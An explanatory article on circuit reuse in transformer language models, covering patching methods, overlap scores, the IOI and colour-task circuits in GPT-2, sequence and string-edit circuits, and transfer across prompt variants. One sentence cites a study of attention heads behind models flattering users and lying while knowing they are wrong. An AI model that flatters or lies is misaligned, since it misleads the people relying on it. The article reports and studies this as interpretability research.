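# Reuse of neural network circuits across inputs, and what it implies for superposition

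## Circuits, components and the ways they can be reused

Circuit reuse occurs when a trained neural network uses the same internal parts to compute different outputs. It is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal activations and weights. Most of the evidence comes from language models such as GPT-2. Researchers trace which parts of a model produce the answer in one narrow task, do the same for another task and compare the two sets. The sets often overlap, sometimes heavily.

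The meaning of this overlap is less clear. A network may have learned general routines that it applies in many situations, much as a programmer writes one function and calls it from several places. Or it may lack the room to give unrelated information separate components, since, according to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A general routine does the same thing each time it runs, whereas a component shared for lack of room may do something different for every task.

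### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every later part of the model reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream at any layer as a plain sum:

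stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLP blocks so far

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the key at every position it can attend to. It uses these comparisons to weight the information from those positions, then adds the weighted sum to the residual stream. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. A block linearly maps the vector at that position to a larger number of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and linearly maps the result back to the original size. GPT-2 small, the model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

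Since every output goes into the same sum, a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. The model is therefore a graph whose nodes are the components (heads and MLP blocks), with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024). A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on one task.

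*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the induction circuit as its example. This circuit has two attention heads and one edge between them. Given "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model should continue with "urs". The earlier head adds to each token's residual stream a record of the token before it, so the position of "urs" carries the information that "D" came first. At the final "D", the later head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "urs". If the edge between the heads is cut, the later head has no record to match.

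### Finding a circuit

The basic tool is activation patching. A researcher needs two inputs that differ in one respect, a clean one and a corrupted one, and a number that measures the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output with the saved value. If the score of "Rome" drops and the score of "Paris" rises, the component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each component. Path patching, a more precise version, changes only what a single later component receives, which tests one edge, or connection between two components.

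Patching detects only components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt matters. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" exposes the components that handle the person. Components that prepare the model to name a country behave identically on both prompts, so patching misses them even if the answer depends on them. The results also depend on whether the patch corrupts or restores an activation. If a later component needs both of two earlier ones, corrupting either breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If one of the two is enough, corrupting just one has no effect, and only restoring them reveals their role. Ablation is a blunter method that replaces an activation with zero or an average and needs no second prompt.

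The graph's 32,491 edges are too many to test by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. ACDC replaces the activation on one edge with its corrupted value and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. It then tests the next edge. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. The result depends on the threshold, and it depends strongly on the corrupted data.

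ACDC still needs a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

score ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a and a′ are a component's activations on the clean and corrupted inputs, and L measures the output. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole model. The estimate fails when the gradient is flat at the clean input but a real patch would change the output a lot. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs (they use five). RelP (relevance patching) keeps the same product but replaces the gradient with a coefficient, computed by passing the output score back through the network under fixed rules that treat attention weights and normalisation as constants. For MLP outputs in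 GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, report a correlation with real patching of 0.956, against 0.006 for the plain gradient.

Researchers test a candidate circuit's faithfulness by running the model on clean inputs while feeding corrupted values along every edge outside the circuit. If the full model scores b on clean inputs and b′ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores m in this test, then faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′). A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's clean score, and 0 means it scores no better than the corrupted run.

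A circuit therefore depends partly on the procedure used to find it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning varies with the graph, the rule for selecting edges and the test of faithfulness.

### Scoring the overlap

Studies usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose one task uses heads 1, 2 and 3 and MLP block 0, and another uses heads 2 and 3 and MLP blocks 0 and 5. They share three components out of five, so the index is 0.6. Some studies instead report the proportion of one circuit that reappears in the other, here three out of four, or 75%. Because the same overlap can give different figures, comparisons between papers have to account for which measure each one uses.

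Some overlap between circuits is due to chance. Two random sets of K heads out of N share K²/N heads on average. For sets of 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, that is nine shared heads, or a Jaccard index of about 0.14. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads behind flattery and lying, with K set near the square root of N so that about one shared head is expected by chance. It tests the excess against a hypergeometric distribution (the distribution of overlaps between random draws).

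Even an overlap well above chance is weak evidence that two circuits share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits from one task on another and measured their faithfulness on the new task. Their circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") has a component Jaccard index of 0.58 with their circuit for matching a capital to its country. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index is symmetric, so it cannot capture this difference, which arises partly because the category circuit is much larger and so more likely to contain the components another task needs.

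### Components, edges and functions

"The same circuit" can mean that the same components matter, that the same edges matter, or that the components do the same job. Two tasks can share components without sharing edges or jobs. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, followed by an MLP block, C. In the first task, the model repeats a word from earlier in the text. A records which word preceded each word, B uses that record to determine what to copy, and C uses only the embedding to favour words that fit the grammar. The only edge among the three runs from A to B. In the second task, the model completes a range of years. A fetches the century, B fetches the last two digits of the starting year, and C combines them and favours later years. The edges among the three now run from A to C and from B to C.

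All three components matter on both tasks, so their Jaccard index is 3/3, or 1. The tasks use three edges in total and share none, so the edge index is 0. No component does the same job on both tasks. The weights are the same each time, and only the input determines which connections carry useful information. Even a shared edge would not show that the components had the same function, because A could pass a name to B on one task and a number on the other.

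Real circuits show a similar gap between components and edges. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and found a component index of at least 0.25 for every pair of tasks, but the edge index was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Part of that gap is expected because there are about 200 times as many edges as components to choose from.

Circuits can also share a function when their structures differ. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both solve the task perfectly and share 96 edges, 4.1% of the edges found in either. This proves that such pairs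 exist, but it doesn't estimate typical overlap, because the search was designed to minimise overlap. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports a comparable result for tasks on cycles, such as finding the day twelve days after Wednesday. In the model Qwen, the circuits for seven families of these tasks share few neurons. Yet activations from one task could partly repair another, and did so substantially better when the two tasks applied matching operations.

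### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in its activation space. A neuron or component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others that are active.

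Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can represent its features in orthogonal directions that are not aligned with its neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features.

### Four explanations of a shared component

Two tasks can share a component for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply within the same pair of circuits.

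A component used in two tasks may do the same job in both. If so, its output should carry the same kind of information on each task, activations from one task should work when patched into the other, and it should matter less on unrelated tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) supports this for a single task posed in two prompting styles. On average, 73% of the relevant heads were common to both styles, and these heads produced the same outputs. But the paper also reports that a head common to different tasks often produces distinct outputs for each. The shared job may also be smaller than it looks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between a symbolic task and one in ordinary language, but both ended in a yes or no, so the shared heads may have handled only the answer.

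Alternatively, the component may hold different features for each task. Ablating it then damages both tasks, but patching activations from one task into the other does not help, and the overlap shrinks once researchers look at neurons or directions inside the component. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that this is common. The researchers split the outputs of GPT-2 small's heads into features and examined the ten most closely tied to each head. In about 90% of heads, the ten were not all related, which suggests that the head does at least two different things. They confirmed this for one head by ablation on two purpose-built datasets. This explanation is the closest to superposition but does not require it, because a head in GPT-2 small writes through 64 dimensions, enough for dozens of features with no overlap.

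A third possibility is that every task needs the component. It should then appear in the circuits of unrelated tasks, and ablating it should hurt all of them to a similar degree. This distinguishes it from a component that does a job only two related tasks share. The edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block in GPT-2 small is a likely example. Hanna and colleagues describe it as often crucial, and a circuit without it can fail completely. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, suggest that MLP blocks in general play this role, for example by storing knowledge and putting tokens into a usable form.

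Finally, the overlap may be an artefact of the measurement. A method that favours certain components will select them on every task, and the overlap should then change with the method, the cut-off or the corrupted inputs. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for a single task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, which is a concern for any study that relies on one method.

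Random noise is easier to rule out than this sort of bias. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, split the data for each task in half and traced a circuit on each half. The two circuits for a task agreed at least as well as circuits for different tasks did, so the overlap between tasks was not caused by a small sample. But both halves went through the same procedure, so a bias in that procedure would affect both circuits. Detecting such a bias requires a second method or an intervention on the shared component itself.

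## One circuit for two tasks in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran an early intervention of this kind in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They started from the IOI circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had mapped in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found that GPT-2 Medium uses most of the attention heads in its IOI circuit for a second task, about the colours of objects. When they forced four heads to behave on the colour task as they do on IOI, accuracy on the colour task almost doubled.

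### The IOI circuit

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should score "Mary" higher than "John" as the next word. Wang and colleagues measured this with the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which the researchers sorted into seven classes.

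They found the heads by path patching, working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly changed the logit difference, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on, which is the reverse of the order in which the model runs them. Their second prompt replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice.

The first important step happens at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get the same information indirectly, by attending to "and", where previous-token heads have recorded the "John" before it. Induction heads would normally copy "and", but here their output marks "John" as repeated and indicates where the first one is. So even a well-understood head can have a different use in a new circuit.

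At the final word, "to", four inhibition heads read this information. They attend mainly to the second "John", which receives 0.51 of their attention on average, and their output changes the queries of the next heads. This output carries two signals, which identify the name "John" and the position of the first "John". The position signal has the larger effect, and together the two signals account for the whole average difference between the next heads' attention to the two names.

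Those next heads are the three name movers, which attend from "to" to the earlier names and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. The inhibition heads have reduced the name movers' attention to "John", so the name movers place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, and "Mary" becomes the answer. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the internal representations of many names through each head's weights. The name that went in was among the top five candidates that came out more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

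The two remaining classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. The two negative name movers lower the score of the names they attend to, perhaps because this hedging reduces the penalty for confident mistakes in training. The eight backup name movers take over if the main ones fail. When the researchers ablated all three main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did worse on a harder test, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still agree. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two apart by as much as 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit must be missing something. Performance also depends on the prompt. Adding a sentence that repeats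 "Mary" raises the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, although ablating all the MLP blocks after the first leaves the model unable to do the task.

### The same heads in a task about colours

In the Colored Objects task, the prompt lists three objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", followed by a question about the colour of one of them. A worked example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 small performs poorly on this task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three.

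The researchers first repeated the IOI analysis on the larger model and found the same kinds of head, though one behaved differently. The negative mover, head 19.1 (head 1 in layer 19), attended only to the repeated name and lowered its score, which helps the model answer correctly. It was the most important single contributor to the logit difference.

For Colored Objects, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with a version that asked about a different object. Three rounds of path patching then traced the circuit backwards:

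- The heads with the largest direct effect on the output were mover heads, which attend to the listed colours and copy them. Most were the same heads that copy names in IOI. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 alone accounted for 28% and 13% of the logit difference.
- Three content-gatherer heads had the largest effect on the movers' queries. They attend from the end of the prompt to the question, especially to the name of the object. When the researchers blocked this attention, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.
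- Duplicate-token and induction heads had the largest effect on the content gatherers. They link the object in the question to its earlier mention in the list, and they too largely matched the heads from IOI.

Both circuits detect a repeated word, use the repetition to direct the mover heads, and copy the word those heads attend to. But in IOI the repeated name is the one to avoid, while in Colored Objects the repeated object shows where to find the answer.

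Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage and compared the two circuits. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The IOI circuit therefore has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28.

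Two random sets of these sizes would share far fewer heads:

expected overlap = 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

Chance alone would give a Jaccard index of about 0.04, so it cannot explain the 78% overlap. The researchers picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI, so the 78% is not an estimate of how much two tasks typically share.

### Repairing the colour circuit

When GPT-2 Medium made a mistake on Colored Objects, it always named one of the other two listed colours. In IOI, inhibition heads solve this kind of problem by steering the movers away from the wrong candidate. These heads were also active on Colored Objects, but they didn't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, and patching them slightly improved the model's performance. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which is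 often a sign that a head is idle.

Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

This is better evidence of function reuse than the overlap, because it tests a prediction about what the heads do. Researchers had identified the inhibition heads' role using only names. If an inhibition head reduces the movers' attention to whatever it attends to, then making it attend to a wrong colour should make the movers attend less to that colour. A head that held unrelated features for the two tasks would not be expected to have this effect.

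The mover heads changed as predicted. On prompts the model already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. Across the model, the heads whose contribution increased most tended to be those with the largest direct effect on the answer before the repair (rank correlation 0.69).

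The researchers had to know which colours were wrong in order to direct the heads, so the 93.7% accuracy does not measure what the model can do on its own. The result for the negative mover is unsurprising, because a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help when it attends to wrong answers. The inhibition heads are more informative, since most of their effect passes through the movers, but they do not do this job on Colored Objects without intervention. The experiment therefore shows function reuse in the movers, which copy in both tasks without intervention, and shows that the inhibition heads could do the same job in both tasks if they received the right input.

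Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), a later study of GPT-2 small, offers a reason why inhibition can work on colours as well as names. The study replaced the output of an inhibition head with a vector along one direction taken from the head's own weights. A vector pointing one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and a vector pointing the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. The signal therefore seems to carry only the order of the items, which would let it apply to any list.

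### The contrast with greater-than

The 78% overlap would mean little if every pair of circuits shared most of their heads, so Merullo and colleagues also compared IOI with the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023). Seven heads carry the last two digits of the starting year to the end of the prompt, and MLP blocks 8 to 11 use those digits to raise the scores of later years.

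Merullo and colleagues report essentially no overlap between this circuit and the IOI circuit, either in the heads or in what they do. The published lists share two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, but that is close to chance, since random sets of 7 and 26 heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small would share 1.3 on average.

They also traced the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Medium and found 18 components, of which three (17%) were in the IOI circuit and four (22%) in the Colored Objects circuit. For prompts such as "The capital of France is", four of the 16 components (25%) were in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits.

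These percentages understate how much the circuits' attention heads overlap. The researchers did not patch MLP blocks for the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, so those circuits contain none, whereas MLP blocks make up nine of the 18 components for greater-than and nine of the 16 for capitals. Counting only heads, greater-than shares three of its nine with IOI and capitals shares four of its seven, while chance would give less than one in each case. The four heads that capitals shares with IOI are all movers, which attend to the country and raise the score of its capital. The contrast with IOI is therefore clear in the earlier stages of processing, but much weaker in the final step, which produces the answer.

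The greater-than circuit also provides evidence of function reuse. When the researchers ablated every edge outside it, GPT-2 small kept 98.8% of its performance on prompts about when an event started and ended, and 88.9% on prompts about a range of prices. Stronger evidence is that the model used the same circuit even where favouring larger numbers gave the wrong answer. If the prompt states the year a war *ended* and asks for the year it started, the answer should be earlier, but GPT-2 small still favours later years.

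The overlap between the two tasks also varies with model size. In a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, IOI and Colored Objects shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the top heads were still movers. In XL, four of the top ten for IOI also acted as movers on Colored Objects, although other heads had larger effects on that task. Larger models thus appear to keep the function but use different heads for it. One possible explanation is that tasks share heads in smaller models partly for lack of room. Another is that larger models contain more heads that do the same thing, and the two tasks happen to rely on different copies.

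### Continuing sequences

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for reuse among much more similar tasks. GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months, embedded in prompts such as "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in". The corrupted prompts replaced the items with random ones of the same kind, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". The researchers removed components one at a time and kept a component only if performance fell below 80% of the original without it.

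All three circuits included heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1, and ablating any one of them reduced a circuit's performance by 28% to 79%. Head 4.4 links neighbouring items if they are in order. In a prompt with ordered months and scrambled numerals, it connected the months but not the numerals. Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the end of the prompt. Head 9.1 then attends to the latest item and promotes the one after it. For most prompts, the correct answer became the model's leading candidate only after MLP block 9.

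Head 9.1 seems to work with an item's rank. Its weights turn "78" into "79" and "six" into "seventh". Given "August", they produce "eighth" and "ninth" rather than "September", as if August were the eighth item in a list. Head 0.1 is less specific to sequences. It is one of the duplicate-token heads in IOI and probably responds here to the words that every prompt repeats.

The paper lists the heads in each circuit, so the sequence circuits can be compared with one another and with IOI. The circuits for numerals and number words share 13 of the 20 heads they use between them, a Jaccard index of 0.65. The months circuit has an index of 0.42 with the numerals circuit and 0.45 with the number-words circuit. The three sequence circuits share only two, four and two heads with IOI, while random sets of the same sizes would share between two and four.

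Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table gives the logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The IOI circuit fails on all three tasks, even though this version includes every MLP block. The sequence circuits transfer better, but only in some directions. The months circuit lacks much of what the other two tasks require, while both of the other circuits outperform the full model on months. Sharing a core of heads therefore doesn't make the circuits interchangeable.

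In the larger model Llama-2-7B, the researchers ablated the 80 to 90 heads involved in continuing each kind of sequence. The model then failed on at least 92% of the two-digit additions and subtractions it had previously solved, compared with 20% to 33% after ablation of 100 random heads. Arithmetic and counting may share a routine. The model may also need these heads for almost any task, which the researchers can't rule out because they tested only prompts that involve numbers or sequences.

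### Combining circuits for string edits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, asked whether circuits can work as building blocks. They trained a small transformer (about 58 million parameters) on ten operations that edit a string of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats the last symbol, "repeat" writes the whole string twice, "reverse" writes it backwards, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end.

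Their circuits consist of individual activations inside the attention and MLP blocks, a much finer unit than a head. For each operation, the researchers trained a mask that keeps some activations and replaces the others with their averages. The training minimised

loss = disagreement with the full model + λ × size of the circuit

where λ sets how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. The resulting circuits kept between 13% of the activations (for copy) and 39% (for prepend, which puts the second of two strings before the first).

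Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more with each other, at 0.36 to 0.42. Each keeps 16% of the activations, and random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.09. Again, overlap did not predict whether one circuit could do another's task. Reverse and swap have an index of 0.42, yet the reverse circuit gets only 1% of swap problems right. The echo, repeat and swap circuits copied strings with accuracies of 83%, 90% and 65%, while the copy circuit scored zero on echo and repeat. This fits the idea that the larger circuits contain a copying routine and add something to it.

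Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation in either one. The repeat circuit solves 6% of echo problems and the reverse circuit solves none, but the merged circuit solves 78%. On shift problems, the swap circuit scores 7% and the reverse circuit 0%, while merging them raises accuracy to 33%.

It is less clear that the merged circuits combine two operations. Echoing the last symbol does not require reversing anything, and the merged circuit keeps about 28% of the activations, nearly twice as many as the echo circuit. It may succeed only because it happens to include enough of what echo needs. The merged circuit also contains every activation in the reverse circuit, but its accuracy on reverse is 10%, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. This may be partly because the researchers filled in the missing activations with averages from the repeat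 task. Either way, the reverse circuit does not behave like a self-contained module, which would keep working when other parts were added.

Li and Subramani later objected that the shared components Merullo, Lan, Mondorf and their colleagues found may be ones that every task needs. The comparisons with greater-than, capitals and IOI partly address this, but they cover only a few tasks and often leave out the MLP blocks. Later studies tested directly whether circuits for unrelated tasks overlap as much as circuits for related ones.

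## The same task with altered prompts

If a circuit carries out a general procedure, it should keep working when the prompt changes but the task doesn't. Testing this doesn't require judging how closely two tasks are related. Results range from near-total reuse to circuits with almost no edges in common, depending on how researchers altered the prompt and traced the circuit.

### Fixed weights and changing connections

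A transformer's fixed weights determine only how strongly one component can affect another. The actual effect also depends on the input, partly because of attention. The output of a head at position i is

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, W is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. These shares change with every prompt. If Aᵢⱼ is close to zero, almost nothing at position j reaches position i through this head, however large the weights in W are.

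The nonlinear functions in the MLP blocks have a similar effect. A neuron in GPT-2 outputs almost zero when its input is strongly negative, so small changes in the outputs of earlier components barely affect it. On another prompt, the same neuron may be active and pass those changes on.

An edge can therefore matter on one prompt and not on the next, which is adaptive rewiring. A fixed module does one job through the same connections whatever the input, though it can attend to different words. In the induction circuit, the later head attends to a different position in every text, but it always uses the earlier head's output to find that position. If the circuit rewired, the later head would use that output in some texts and a different component's output in others. Researchers have to compare edges as well as heads to distinguish rewiring from a fixed module.

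### Repeating both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this comparison for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They wrote two variants of the prompt, and "Mary" is the correct answer in both:

- DoubleIO begins "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy", followed by "John gave a drink to".
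- TripleIO also inserts "Mary sat on a bench" before the final sentence.

The simple algorithm attributed to the circuit should fail on both DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, because it discards every name that occurs more than once and so has no name left to output. If it discarded only the most frequent name, it would answer "John" on TripleIO. Yet GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. Wang and colleagues had already seen that repeating "Mary" caused more errors. To check that the extra sentence alone was not responsible, they had it repeat "John" instead, and the error rate was only 0.4%. They left open how the circuit behaves when "Mary" is repeated.

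To find out how the model solves the variants, Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and restored paths that Wang and colleagues had left out. They also repeated the path patching for each class of head, and the same heads had the largest effects. The table compares the resulting circuits.

| | Original prompt | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
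| Edges in the circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of edges that are in the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Logit difference, full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Logit difference, circuit for this prompt | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Logit difference, original circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |

The circuits for the variants thus contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. Because the search started from the original circuit, it is better evidence of what the variants need in addition than of whether they still need every original edge.

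The ten or twenty new edges all start from the additional occurrences of "Mary". Each path from the second "John" to a duplicate-token head has a matching path from the second "Mary" to the same head. Each edge in this circuit is defined by a word as well as a pair of components, so the same connection counts as new when it starts from another word. This looks more like a fixed module running on a second repeated name than like rewiring.

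The new edges lower the model's accuracy because they make the inhibition heads suppress "Mary" as well as "John". Two of the four inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, still attend mostly to the second "John", which may explain why the model usually gets the answer right. GPT-2 small also does better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues tentatively trace this to head 2.2, a previous-token head that favours whichever name appears first, a preference absent from the original algorithm.

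### A circuit that outperforms its model

The last row of the table shows that the original circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model on both variants. Its faithfulness, here the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, is 1.285 on DoubleIO and 2.586 on TripleIO. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, a ratio above 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does. This is a complication because a circuit that explains how the model works should not be much better at the task than the model.

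Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 hacking", after their label for the second occurrence of the subject, "John". It arises from the way researchers test a circuit:

1. They replace everything that travels along edges outside the circuit with an average over many prompts.
2. In the original circuit, the paths into the duplicate-token heads start only from the second "John", because no other name occurs twice in the original prompts.
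3. On DoubleIO, the test therefore removes the information that "Mary" also occurs twice.
4. The inhibition heads receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, and they steer the name movers away from it.

The attention patterns fit this account. In the full model, inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". When the original circuit runs alone, the same head gives more than twice as much attention to "John". Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction.

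The original circuit's high score is therefore not evidence that it generalizes, because the test removes the information that makes the variants hard. The evidence that the heads are reused comes instead from path patching in the full model, which identified the same name movers and inhibition heads on all three prompts. These heads seem to do the same jobs, although the inhibition heads now suppress either name. But the new circuits recover only 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, so they leave part of its behaviour unexplained. The experiment supports reuse of the components and, less directly, of their functions, but it does not support the simple algorithm.

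Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) later provided an independent check in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. One of the IOI variants they tested has the same form as DoubleIO, with "Mary was talking on the phone" in the middle. The edges in their circuits connect whole components, regardless of the word, and their corrupted prompts change only the second "John". Both the original and corrupted prompts therefore repeat "Mary", so this form of S2 hacking cannot occur.

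In GPT-2 small, the circuit from ordinary IOI prompts had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the variant, slightly above the 0.56 of the variant's own circuit. When the researchers ablated each edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients, the scores were 0.95 and 0.92, respectively. On ordinary prompts, the variant's circuit scored 0.55 with gradient estimates, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary circuit, but both scored 0.94 with direct ablation. These transfer results are better evidence for reuse than the original circuit's performance in the earlier study.

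### Transfer across 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues also tested how common such transfer is. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, and the model has to name what one box contains. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of names, the word order or the kind of label. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran each model on the tasks it could do reasonably well.

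For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges. They then ran that circuit on another variant's prompts and calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of the target variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the transferred circuit

with both circuits running on the target's prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the variation they would expect from drawing a new set of test prompts, typically about 0.06.

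| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer in both directions, 16 in only one and four in neither.

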